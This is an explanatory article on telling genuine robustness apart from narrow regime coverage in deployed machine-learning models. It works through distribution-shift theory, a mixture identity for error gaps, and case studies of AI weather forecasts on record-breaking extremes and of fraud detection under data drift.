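# Telling robustness from narrow regime coverage in deployed AI models

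## What a good production record can and cannot show

A deployed AI model is one that people rely on outside the laboratory, such as a filter that sorts incoming mail or a program that forecasts tomorrow's weather. Its operator can store its outputs and later compare them with the outcomes. These scored outputs make up the model's production record, which is often the best evidence anyone has about the model because it comes from real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for NIST, the US standards agency, points out that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot account for the dynamics of the real world.

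A model can have a good record for months or years either because it copes with many kinds of conditions or because it has met only one kind, which happens to suit it. The average score can be the same in both cases. The difference appears when conditions change and only the second model starts to fail, by which time people have come to depend on it. Telling the two apart earlier requires knowing which conditions the record contains and how the model did in each.

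### Regimes and shifts

A regime is a set of conditions under which the inputs, the outcomes and the relation between them stay roughly the same. A spam filter, for example, faces one regime in ordinary weeks and another during phishing waves. In most weeks the mail is a familiar mix of letters, newsletters and junk. During a phishing wave, criminals send huge numbers of messages that imitate a bank or a parcel service, and for some days junk and genuine mail look much alike. Where one regime ends and the next begins is partly a matter of choice, and an analyst who draws the borders too coarsely will miss differences within a regime.

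Regime coverage means which regimes a record or training set contains, and how much of each. A filter deployed just after the last phishing wave has a record of only one regime, even if it has sorted ten million messages.

Robustness is performance that stays acceptable when the regime changes. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from a risk framework that the agency is now revising, distinguishes it from reliability using definitions from an international standard. It defines reliability as performing as required for a given time "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining the level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". A long production record is direct evidence of reliability, but whether it is also evidence of robustness depends on which regimes it covers.

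Any change between the data that a model was built or scored on and the data that it now receives is a distribution shift. Statisticians sort shifts by which part of the data moved. Write X for a message and Y for the truth about it, junk or genuine. The probability of meeting a given pair, P(X, Y), is P(Y|X) × P(X), and equally P(X|Y) × P(Y), where P(Y|X) is the probability of Y given X. Three things can then happen to the filter:

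- The user subscribes to a dozen newsletters. The filter now receives more long messages with pictures, but a message with a given wording is as likely to be junk as it ever was. P(X) has changed and P(Y|X) has not. This is covariate shift.
- The user's address leaks, and junk goes from a tenth of the mail to half. Each piece of junk still looks like junk, and genuine mail looks as it did. P(Y) has changed and P(X|Y) has not. This is label shift. A filter tuned to the old proportions will now let too much through.
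- Criminals copy the bank's monthly notice word for word. A text that used to be genuine is now probably junk. P(Y|X) has changed, which is concept drift.

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track what students know, describes concept drift as perhaps the hardest of the three kinds of shift to adapt to, because it changes P(Y|X), which a supervised model tries to estimate. A change of regime usually combines these shifts. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the documentation of a software toolkit for checking data, warns that real events often involve all three at once. In a phishing wave, for example, more messages are about parcels, more of the mail is junk, and some familiar texts have changed meaning.

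### The mixture identity

How far can a recorded error rate mislead? With two regimes, calm and crisis, simple algebra gives the answer. Let r be the share of crisis cases in the record and q the share that the model is going to meet. Each error rate is then a weighted average:

recorded error = (1 − r) × calm error + r × crisis error

future error = (1 − q) × calm error + q × crisis error

Subtract the upper line from the lower one and collect the terms:

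future error − recorded error = (q − r) × (crisis error − calm error)

*Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Poudel, 2026) proves this identity for a model's training mix and its later use, and the same algebra holds for a production record. Poudel calls the two factors composition mismatch and regime sensitivity. Composition mismatch, q − r, is the difference between the mix of regimes in the record and the mix to come, which depends on the world rather than the model. Regime sensitivity is a property of the model, its crisis error minus its calm error, and a robust model is one for which this difference is small. If either factor is zero, the gap disappears. A fragile model can therefore keep an excellent record for years, because its fragility doesn't raise its error as long as the mix of regimes stays the same.

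Suppose two spam filters, A and B, both misfile 5% of messages in calm weeks. During a phishing wave A misfiles 6% and B misfiles 40%. Their regime sensitivities are 1 point and 35 points. The average error depends on how much of the mail comes from phishing waves:

| Share of crisis messages | Error of filter A | Error of filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 5.02% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 22.5% |

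If the record covers only calm periods, nobody can tell the filters apart. Including a few crisis messages barely helps if one looks only at the average error. With 2,500 messages, of which 50 come from a phishing wave, the expected gap between the filters is 0.68 points, and chance alone moves the difference between two such error rates by about 0.6 points. An operator who required an error below 6% would usually pass both. Scoring the 50 crisis messages separately reveals the difference, because filter A gets about three of them wrong and filter B about twenty. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of model monitoring, describes this as a general difficulty, in that failures often occur in a small part of the input space and stay hidden in global metrics until someone breaks the results down by subgroup.

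The identity has two conditions. It holds for the crisis share that actually occurs, which nobody knows in advance (and which the training data did not help to predict in Poudel's test on stock indices). It also assumes that the two error rates stay fixed. If the next phishing wave is harder to detect than the last, filter A's 6% may rise to 15%, in addition to any change caused by the composition mismatch. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) makes a related division for performance changes in general, splitting the change in average loss into a part due to different inputs and a part due to a different relation between inputs and outcomes.

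### Many predictions, few regimes

A very long production record sometimes does cover most of the regimes that exist, but the number of predictions is a poor guide to whether it does, because regimes persist. For example, a thousand messages from the same quiet month show how a model handles quiet mail, but they amount to little more than one observation about which regimes exist.

Poudel puts a number on this. Conditions switch between calm and crisis with fixed probabilities at each time step, which makes them a two-state Markov chain. The method is to cut the record into blocks so long that the chain has nearly forgotten its earlier state from one block to the next, and then to count the blocks. Their number, the effective sample size n_eff, satisfies

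n_eff ≥ n g / (ln(n C) + 2)

Here n is the number of predictions, one per time step, and ln is the natural logarithm. The spectral gap g measures how fast the influence of the chain's starting state fades. It equals the probability of entering a crisis from calm plus the probability of leaving a crisis, provided that their sum is at most 1. C is 1 divided by the long-run share of the rarer regime.

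A trading model with ten years of daily predictions has n = 2,500. If the market has a 1% daily chance of entering a crisis and a 5% daily chance of leaving one, then g = 0.06. In the long run the market spends a sixth of its days in crisis, so C = 6. The bound's numerator is 2,500 × 0.06 = 150 and its denominator is ln(15,000) + 2, or about 11.6, so it guarantees only about 13 near-independent blocks.

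The figure of 13 is conservative, and some of the loss comes from the method of proof. Even for a market with no memory (g = 1, with the same one-sixth share of crisis days), the formula would guarantee only 215 blocks out of 2,500 days. Counting crises directly gives a higher number. With these probabilities, a calm spell lasts 100 days on average and a crisis 20, so there are about 21 crises in ten years. Still, 13 and 21 are of the same order, and both are far below 2,500.

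Predicting more often does not help either, because the evidence about regimes comes from how often the regime changed. If the same model made a prediction every minute of a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, n would rise to 975,000. The chance of a switch at each step would shrink in proportion, so n × g would stay at 150, and the guarantee would fall below 9 blocks because the logarithm grows. The calculation is also optimistic in one respect, since it treats every crisis as a fresh sample of the same thing, when real crises differ. Poudel concedes that two states may not capture the complexity of real regimes.

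If the record contains no crisis, more data from calm periods does not help. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (Li, 2026) proves a version of this for evaluation. Suppose an operator scores two filters during 80% of a year, all of it calm, and a phishing wave fills the unscored 20%. Over the whole year, filter A has a true error of 5.2% and filter B has 12%, but their scored records look the same. Any estimate that uses only the record must therefore be the same for both filters, and it will be wrong by at least 3.4 percentage points for at least one of them. Li's general formula for this unavoidable error is (1 − β)Δ/2, where β is the share of the period that was scored and Δ is the difference between the filters' error rates in the unscored part, here 34 points.

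Poudel has a matching result for training. If a fifth of the messages in a phishing wave are of a kind that never appears in calm weeks, a filter trained only on calm weeks cannot learn whether those messages are junk, however large its training set. Whatever rule the filter follows, there is a possible world in which it gets at least half of them wrong, which adds at least ten percentage points to its error rate during the wave.

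### Did conditions change, and did the score hold?

To use a record as evidence, then, one has to ask about the conditions as well as the score. There are four combinations.

| Did conditions change? | Did the score hold? | What this supports |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The model works in this regime. It may be robust or merely untested elsewhere. |
| Yes | Yes | Robustness, if the change was of a kind that could have hurt the model. |
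| Yes | No | Regime sensitivity, unless the task simply became harder for any method. |
| Not visibly | No | Concept drift, a fault in the data, or a change in something that nobody measured. |

A score that holds under changed conditions is good evidence of robustness only if the changes would probably have lowered the score of a model that wasn't robust. This condition is easy to overlook, and it is an instance of what the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo calls severity. *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) quotes her weak version, which says that data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method was "practically incapable of finding flaws" in it. Her strong version adds that passing a test is evidence for the claim if the test was highly capable of finding flaws and found few or none. *Falsifying Discriminant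 Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies this reasoning to predictive algorithms, with a test designed so that a model with the flaw in question would very probably fail it.

A record from only calm periods has no severity as a test of how the spam filters handle phishing waves, because filter B passes it as easily as filter A. Fifty crisis messages make a severe test if errors are independent, because a filter with a 40% error rate then has less than one chance in ten thousand of getting six or fewer wrong. If all fifty belong to the same wave, however, the errors are not independent, and a good result shows mainly that this particular wave did little harm.

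Many shifts do no harm. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) studied models that classify the rows of a new table without retraining, using 14 datasets with a known shift. On seven of the datasets, the loss of accuracy was under 4.8 points, the threshold they set to allow for sampling error, and on one of those seven accuracy rose by 9.4 points. On the other seven, it fell by between 7.4 and 83.5 points. A lemma in the paper shows how the results can differ so much. Accuracy changes only if the shift makes the cases that the model gets wrong more or less common. If the filter sorts the new newsletters correctly, and they replace other mail that it also sorted correctly, its accuracy will stay the same even though its inputs have changed a good deal. The unchanged accuracy is not evidence of how well the filter would work in a phishing wave.

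The lemma applies only when every case that can occur under the new conditions could also have occurred under the old ones. It covers changes in how often those cases occur. If the regime is wholly new, the model's old mistakes don't show how it will perform there.

An alarm for novel inputs can go off when a model is working well and stay silent when it is failing. In an experiment with a wireless network model, *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) reports that an alarm for changed inputs went off in 43% of the time windows from one harmless condition but in only 13% of those from a condition that severely degraded the model. Operators rely on such alarms because true outcomes often arrive late or only for some cases, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, even though measures of input change correlate only weakly with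 actual loss of performance. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, notes that operators can also detect a change in a model's predictions without knowing the outcomes, but that this change alone does not establish that the predictions have got worse.

A score that falls after conditions change often shows regime sensitivity, but it can also fall because the new period is harder for every model. Scoring a baseline, a simple or established alternative, on the same cases helps distinguish the two. If an old list of banned words also misfiles three times as much mail as usual, the mail was harder to sort, and the filter's own decline counts less against it in comparison with other filters, though users still suffer from it. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), on credit models that have become worse at separating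 good borrowers from bad, proposes testing first whether a changed mix of borrowers explains the drop, then whether covariate shift does. The validator attributes only the remainder to the model, in line with concept drift. The remainder may not all be due to the model, because any change that the first two steps failed to measure is also included in it.

Input monitoring cannot detect the change in the last row of the table. When P(Y|X) changes and P(X) does not, the inputs do not show the change. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains this for systems that make risk decisions. The copied bank notice, for example, has the same text as last month's and can be identified as a fraud only from the outcomes. A broken data feed can also lower the score, and the operator needs to distinguish the two causes because retraining a model does not repair a feed.

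Three methods supply most of the missing information. Shift detection compares incoming data with reference data, in batches or case by case, to check whether conditions have changed. An out-of-distribution test scores the model on conditions absent from its training data. A record scored by condition gives a separate error rate and case count for each regime that has occurred in use. Only the out-of-distribution test can measure the model's error on a regime before it appears in the record, and only if somebody thought to include that regime.

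## AI weather forecasts on ordinary days and on record-breaking ones

Weather forecasting is a good field for distinguishing a robust model from one that has been used only in favourable conditions. Every forecast can be checked against the actual weather within days, and physics-based models provide an established baseline for the same cases.

Models that learn from past weather have had excellent scores since 2022. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) review 73 studies in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*. They cite a comparison in which Google DeepMind's GraphCast did better than the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 targets. They add that such scores average over the whole globe and every available day, whereas people usually need a forecast most when the weather is extreme.

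### How the two kinds of model work

A physics-based model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and computes the next state by solving the equations of air motion on a grid. It has to approximate processes smaller than a grid cell, such as convection in clouds, which causes errors. But the equations don't limit its output to values that have occurred before. The usual baseline is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

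Most learned models contain no such equations. Their developers train them on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines old observations with a physics-based model to cover the whole globe. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) describes one such model, GraphCast. GraphCast takes in the two most recent states of the atmosphere, on a grid of quarter-degree cells (about 28 km across at the equator), and predicts the state six hours later. It then uses its own output as input for the next step, and repeats this to forecast days ahead. Training adjusts about 37 million parameters to minimize the squared difference between the forecasts and ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017.

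Training a weather model to minimise squared error can lead it to understate extremes, even when its training data contained plenty of them. A forecast that puts a sharp storm in the wrong place is penalised twice, once where it forecast the storm and once where the storm occurred. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A forecast that blurs a weaker storm over both places has a lower squared error.

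### Scoring the records separately

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) scored the models only on unprecedented weather, to find out how they perform beyond the range of their training data. They defined a record for each variable, grid cell and calendar month. For example, the August heat record for a cell in California is the highest August temperature in ERA5 for that cell from 1979 to 2017, sampled at four fixed times of day. A test-year value counts as record-breaking if it exceeds that figure. The records stay fixed through the test period because nobody retrained the models on the new extremes.

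The test year, 2020, had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records on land outside Antarctica. With 244,450 land cells scored at two times a day, there were about 179 million cases, and one in 1,100 was a heat record. If a model's squared error on heat records were ten times its squared error on everything else, its overall mean squared error would rise by less than 1%.

Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. They computed the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) for forecasts up to ten days ahead.

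| Cases scored (2020) | Temperature | Wind speed |
|---|---|---|
| All days | GraphCast and Fuxi better than HRES at most lead times, Pangu-Weather not | All three learned models better than HRES at nearly all lead times |
| Records only | HRES better than all three, for heat and for cold, at almost all lead times | HRES better than all three at almost all lead times |

The ranking of AI models and HRES reverses on record-breaking days. Records are so rare that the error over all days is practically the error on ordinary days. A model that does better than HRES on ordinary days and worse on records must therefore have the larger regime sensitivity in the mixture identity. Records may well be harder for any method, but HRES forecast the same records, so their difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal.

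In forecasts two days ahead, the learned models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. The models underestimated the heat in heat records and the cold in cold records, as if their forecasts were softly capped near the most extreme value in the training data. The error of HRES stayed nearly constant for cold records whatever the margin, and HRES tended only mildly to underestimate heat and wind records. The learned models also forecast too few records in total. Their forecasts of when and where records would fall correlated with one another, which Zhang and colleagues think may come from biases in the shared training data.

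The result held under several changes to the test. HRES also outperformed the learned models in 2018, a year with a different phase of the El Niño cycle, and when Zhang and colleagues kept only the largest exceedance per cell and month. A stricter definition, which compared each day with a 31-day window around the same date, cut the heat records to 90,471 but left the ranking unchanged. The standard comparison may have been unfair because it scored learned models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's own estimate of the actual weather. The researchers therefore also scored operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the same ECMWF estimate as HRES. This raised the number of wind records from 53,345 to 338,235, so the count depends heavily on the reference data, but HRES still had smaller errors.

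The number of independent events is far below 162,751, because neighbouring cells often break records in the same heatwave. The study leaves out rain because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional biases. The GraphCast version behind the 2020 forecasts had two more years of training data, up to 2019, so a few of its "records" may have had precedents in that data. That would have helped GraphCast, but it still did worse than HRES.

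### The forecaster's dilemma

A more serious objection is that Zhang and colleagues picked the cases by outcome, and scoring forecasts on cases picked this way can reward exaggeration. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

Suppose that on a certain kind of July day the temperature is equally likely to reach 36, 38 or 40 degrees, and nobody can tell in advance which. The record is 39. A careful forecaster always predicts 38, and an alarmist always predicts 40. Over all such days, the careful forecaster has a mean squared error of 2.7 and the alarmist 6.7. But if we score only the days that broke the record, the alarmist is exactly right and the careful forecaster is two degrees too low each time.

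The example also shows that some underestimation on records is normal, as is an error that grows with the margin. The careful forecaster underestimates every record, even though 38 is the best possible single forecast. The learned models' errors count against them because they grew much faster than those of HRES on the same events.

However, HRES might also over-predict extremes somewhat, like the alarmist in the July example, since at short lead times it forecast slightly more heat records than occurred. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues selected cases by forecast instead of outcome, taking those in which both HRES and the operational GraphCast forecast a value above the training record. This set includes false alarms, such as days when the alarmist forecast 40 but the temperature reached only 36, so over-prediction increases a model's measured error. HRES again had the smaller errors.

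This check covers only one of the learned models and far fewer cases than the main test. It includes only cases where both GraphCast and HRES forecast a record, so it leaves out the records that GraphCast missed and any false alarms that only HRES raised.

Another comparison used precision, the share of forecast records that then occurred, and recall, the share of actual records that the model had forecast. A model that forecasts records more often usually gains recall and loses precision, so both were measured as each model's forecasts were shifted up or down by multiples of its usual variation. At equal recall, HRES had higher precision than GraphCast for heat, cold and wind. Simply shifting all of GraphCast's forecasts toward the extremes would therefore not fully correct its trouble with records.

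### Removing the strong storms from training

Zhang and colleagues compared models that differ in many ways besides their training data. To isolate the effect of the data, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, retrained a single model, FourCastNet, after removing strong storms from its training set. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the data. Removing the storms is like removing images similar to the test images from an image classifier's training set.

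Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. The researchers deleted every training sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), and the two samples before it. This removed nearly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 on the five-step hurricane scale and a quarter of the data. As a control, they built a second training set of the same size by deleting other samples at random and keeping the strong storms. They trained the model five times on each set, from different random starting points, and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

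The versions scored about the same on global weather, weak cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. They differed only in how well they forecast the intensity of strong cyclones. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of the control version's 255 forecasts had the pressure falling below 970 hPa, the study's threshold for Category 5, though about a day late. The version trained without strong storms forecast that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for the whole five days. When the researchers started this version from a cyclone already stronger than any in its training set, it again forecast weakening, back towards the range it was trained on.

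This is close to a controlled comparison of two models with the same average performance. Both were tested on the same storms, and the random-removal control rules out the smaller training set as the cause, so the difference comes from regime coverage.

The reduced training set still contained many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, but these did not help. Cyclones there draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air instead of from heat released by condensing vapour. In another version of the experiment, the researchers removed strong cyclones from the western Pacific only. That model forecast strengthening for all the Pacific test storms, and on 3 of 13 it did about as well as the fully trained one. It had evidently learned something usable from cyclones in other oceans.

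FourCastNet is older than current models and takes less compute to train, which made 25 training runs feasible. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to have the same failure because those models learn in much the same way. The researchers didn't test newer models or other kinds of extreme weather.

### Dubai's rain and patterns from elsewhere

*Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, reports that a storm on 16 April 2024 dropped 144 mm of rain on Dubai Airport, about a year and a half's worth, and set a national record of 259.5 mm in 24 hours at another station. GraphCast forecast the event well, which seems to contradict everything above.

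Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a 100 by 100 km box around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value for that box in the training data was 33 mm. GraphCast forecast 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event fairly accurately.

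A learned model could do this in two ways. It could extrapolate, inferring a stronger storm from weaker ones in the same place. Or it could apply to Dubai what it had learned from equally strong storms elsewhere, which the researchers call translocation. The storm was unprecedented for Dubai, but the training data contained many winter storms of the same type between 20 and 50 degrees north, with as much rain or more.

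To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers trained GraphCast further on altered data. They capped the rain in all similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm per 12 hours and left the data for Dubai unchanged. GraphCast's rain forecast for April 2024 then dropped to slightly above 30 mm. The cap should have made no difference if the model had been extrapolating from local rain. GraphCast still forecast the winds and pressure pattern correctly, and its global scores in 72 test cases hardly changed.

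This is good evidence that what GraphCast learns about rain in one region affects its forecasts in another. It is slightly less direct than the evidence from the cyclone experiment, which withheld examples, because here the extra training taught the model a false limit on rain. A full test would require training GraphCast from scratch without the similar storms, which the researchers judged too expensive.

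Zhang and colleagues defined records separately for each grid cell, so their test mixes events that were new only locally with events that had no close parallel anywhere. The learned models still did worse than HRES on this mixture. If these models can often apply what they learned from similar events in other regions (translocation), their disadvantage on events without any parallel may be larger than the average over all records suggests.

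GraphCast underpredicted even storms within the global range of its training data. In the five heaviest rain events of this type in 2020 to 2023, between 90 and 100 mm fell in 12 hours. The training data went up to 126 mm, yet GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm. Part of the cause is the smoothing that squared-error training encourages. Fuxi forecast only about 25 mm five days before the Dubai storm, but 44 mm one day before, well above the local maximum in its training data. The training data was the same for both forecasts, so the difference came from the amount of smoothing. Smoothing alone is unlikely to explain the heat and cold records, though, because it gets worse with lead time and HRES had its largest advantage at short lead times.

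### Manufacturing storms that have not happened

Retraining a model without certain storms, to test it on them later, takes a lot of computing, and waiting for a record-breaking storm means the model is first tested when the storm is already causing damage. A model could instead be tested on plausible storms that nobody has observed. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, constructed such storms with NeuralGCM, a model that combines physical equations with learned corrections and makes it possible to calculate how any change in the starting conditions alters the forecast.

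The experiment started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic to Canada in 2022, and tried to turn it into a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which turned west into the US coast in 2012. Each round runs a two-day forecast, measures how far the result is from an intense storm at the target point, and adjusts the starting state slightly to reduce that distance. A penalty keeps the starting state close to the real one. After 1,000 rounds, the altered Fiona turned sharply west and its central pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. Most of the effect came from changes to the surrounding weather, especially a trough of low pressure that the hurricane merged with. None of 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size came near this outcome.

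Such a storm could serve as an out-of-distribution test if a learned model and a detailed physics-based model were both started from the altered state and their forecasts compared. There is no observed outcome, so the physics-based forecast would have to stand in for the truth, and a disagreement would show only that at least one model was wrong. Hakim and Agrawal name two further weaknesses. Their model used cells of 2.8 degrees, which are far too coarse for the core of a hurricane. At 0.7 degrees the storm was weaker, at 929 hPa, but still stronger than Sandy. The method also gives no probability for the storm, so an operator cannot tell how much weight to give a failure on it.

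### Newer models on tropical cyclones

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi are deterministic and give one forecast for each starting state. Newer models are probabilistic and produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts meant to represent the range of possible outcomes. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these newer models on 178 tropical cyclones that reached at least hurricane strength, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. The baseline was IFS-ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

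FGN, a Google DeepMind model, was the strongest of the three. Its developers trained it with a score equal to the average distance between the ensemble members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between the members. An ensemble can do well on this score only if its members are close to the truth and differ from each other by about the right amount. Unlike squared error, this score does not favor a blurred compromise between possible outcomes.

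To score the paths, the researchers turned the storm positions in each ensemble into a map of probability density and looked up the density at the real storm's position. They kept only storms that at least ten members of every ensemble had reproduced at five or more lead times, which left 41 of the 53 storms from 2025. FGN gave the true positions a higher density than IFS-ENS did for about 90% of these storms. Converted from logarithmic scores, its density averaged roughly two and a half times that of IFS-ENS. GenCast, an earlier Google DeepMind ensemble in a version for operational use, did better than IFS-ENS on 78% of the storms.

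Forecasts of peak wind did not improve in the same way. FGN and GenCast both forecast maximum winds that were too weak at short and intermediate lead times, while the average error of IFS-ENS stayed within 10%. The members within each learned ensemble were also too similar, so the actual wind fell outside the ensemble's range too often. FGN reproduced the relation between wind and pressure well. Stronger winds should go with lower central pressure, and the rank correlation between the two was −0.83 for FGN, compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's estimate of the actual weather.

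The weak winds may have a different cause from the errors on heat records. ERA5 understates the peak winds of cyclones, and FGN's wind speeds resembled those in ERA5 even after further training on ECMWF's more accurate data. A model that reproduces a bias in its training data has not necessarily failed to extrapolate. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that the resemblance does not prove that ERA5's bias caused the weak winds.

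The forecaster's dilemma exposes a gap in their selection of storms. All 178 reached hurricane strength, so a model would not score worse for also forecasting many cyclones that never formed. The result for paths is also not universal, as the researchers mention that on another benchmark, TCBench, an American physics-based ensemble forecast paths better than the learned ensembles tested.

### Which abilities carried over

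Across these studies, the ability that carried over best was placing weather systems correctly. In their cyclone experiment, Sun and colleagues explain that large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and those winds are not rare even when the storm is. This suggests that path forecasts should get worse when the steering winds are unusual. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

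A model can also place a weather system correctly partly by luck. Messori and colleagues describe a violent cold front that crossed the US High Plains in December 2022. Three to four days ahead, learned models predicted its timing better than operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. The learned models still missed the extreme drop in temperature at the front's edge. The researchers who studied the front suspect that the learned models gave it the typical speed of past fronts, which was about right in this case.

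AI models could also forecast local records when their training data contained similar events of comparable strength elsewhere, as in Dubai. In the cyclone experiment, training on weaker storms did not enable accurate forecasts of stronger ones, and the learned models in Zhang's test underestimated both the size and the number of records.

The favourable results for FGN do not overturn this finding, because the two main studies tested different generations of model on different questions. Zhang and colleagues scored deterministic models on heat, cold and wind that exceeded local records, while Chalumeau and colleagues scored probabilistic models on cyclones, most of which were probably no stronger than many in the training data. According to Messori and colleagues, almost all evaluations on record-breaking weather have used deterministic models trained on squared error, and there are few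 independent tests of the newer models. Zhang and colleagues expect the newer models to have similar trouble, since they learn from the same ERA5 data. A more encouraging early result comes from a record heatwave in northern China in June 2023, when a learned ensemble gave better probability forecasts than ECMWF's, although both ensembles underestimated the heat in the northeast on average.

Existing methods would be enough for a direct test. Zhang and colleagues have published their code for scoring forecasts of record-breaking weather, and FGN's forecasts from 2025 onwards are in a public archive.

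## Fraud detection when the inputs change and the score does not

A bank that screens payments for fraud often doesn't learn whether its model was right until weeks or months later, when customers dispute charges or investigators close their cases. In the meantime it can see how the payments have changed, but it can't tell from that whether the model still works, because the inputs can change a great deal without affecting the score.

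*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) describes such a case. The study is mainly about whether explanations of a model's decisions stay accurate over time, but Ozechi first had to establish what kind of shift the data contained. The dataset, IEEE-CIS, is a public set of 590,540 payment transactions, each labeled fraudulent or genuine. Ozechi sorted them by date and trained a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, on the first 354,324. The model then classified four later windows of 59,054 transactions each, without retraining.

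### Three tests on the same data

| Window | Fraud rate | Fall in score | Adjusted p-value of the fall | Inputs that changed significantly | Accuracy in telling old from new, inputs only | The same, with fraud label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.32% | −0.027 | 1.000 | 53.7% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 3.49% | −0.013 | 1.000 | 70.2% | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 3.13% | +0.004 | 0.911 | 61.4% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
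| 4 | 3.75% | −0.009 | 1.000 | 64.9% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The score is the ROC-AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen fraud above a randomly chosen genuine payment. Ozechi doesn't say whether a positive change means a better or worse score, but the p-values make sense only if it means worse than in the training period. On that reading, the score fell by 0.004 in one window and rose slightly in the other three. The p-values come from a permutation test, which shuffles the data many times and counts how often the shuffled data produce a fall as large as the real one.

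When four windows are each tested at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, if the tests are independent. Ozechi therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 1.25%, the second with 2.5%, the third with 3.75% and the fourth with 5%. The largest p-value below its limit counts as significant, along with every smaller one. None of the four p-values came close to its limit.

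For the inputs, Ozechi ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test on each of 376 features. The test statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so the study's highest value, 0.225, means that the share of payments below some cut-off differed by 22.5 percentage points between the old data and the new. Chance alone would make about 19 features significant at the 5% level, but between 202 and 264 were. Most of them moved very little, because with samples this large even a gap of 0.006 is significant. The median Jensen–Shannon divergence, which also measures the distance between two distributions, on a scale from 0 to 0.69, was below 0.001 in every window.

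The third test is for concept drift and has four steps:

1. Mark each payment as old (from the training period) or new (from the window).
2. Train a classifier to guess old or new from the inputs alone.
3. Train another that also receives the fraud label.
4. Check whether the label improved the accuracy by more than it does in shuffled data.

If the probability of fraud for given inputs hasn't changed over time, then once the inputs are known, the label doesn't help predict a payment's date. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, formalizes this idea by linking concept drift to whether label and time are statistically independent given the inputs. In Ozechi's data, the label added at most about one point of accuracy, and the adjusted p-value was 0.806 in every window.

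### What the flat score supports

The conditional test could detect little concept drift, so Ozechi's reading of these results as pointing to its absence is a little too strong. Even if fraudsters dropped all their old methods and every fraud now looked like a payment that used to be genuine, the label would reveal the date of only about 8% of payments at a 4% fraud rate. These are the 4% that resemble the old frauds and the 4% that resemble the new ones. If the inputs alone gave 50% accuracy, adding the label would raise it to 54%. If only a fifth of the fraud changed, which would still be serious for a bank, the gain would be at most 0.8 points. Shuffled data produced average gains of up to 0.5 points.

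*General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) proves that for continuous inputs, a conditional test that keeps its promised false-alarm rate under all distributions detects a real change no more often than it raises a false alarm. Such tests work only under further assumptions, such as smooth distributions. In *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, Ba (2026) recommends computing a test's power, the probability that it would have detected a change large enough to matter, before interpreting a negative result. Ba regards a negative result as uninformative if the power is below 80%, but Ozechi gives no power figure.

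The choice of score matters too. ROC-AUC compares frauds with genuine payments regardless of how many there are of each, so a pure label shift cannot change it. Such a shift may still affect the bank. Suppose its model catches 60% of frauds and wrongly blocks 1% of genuine payments. At the first window's fraud rate of 4.32%, 73% of the blocked payments are fraudulent. At the third window's 3.13%, only 66% are, so a larger share of blocked customers have reason to complain, although the ROC-AUC is the same.

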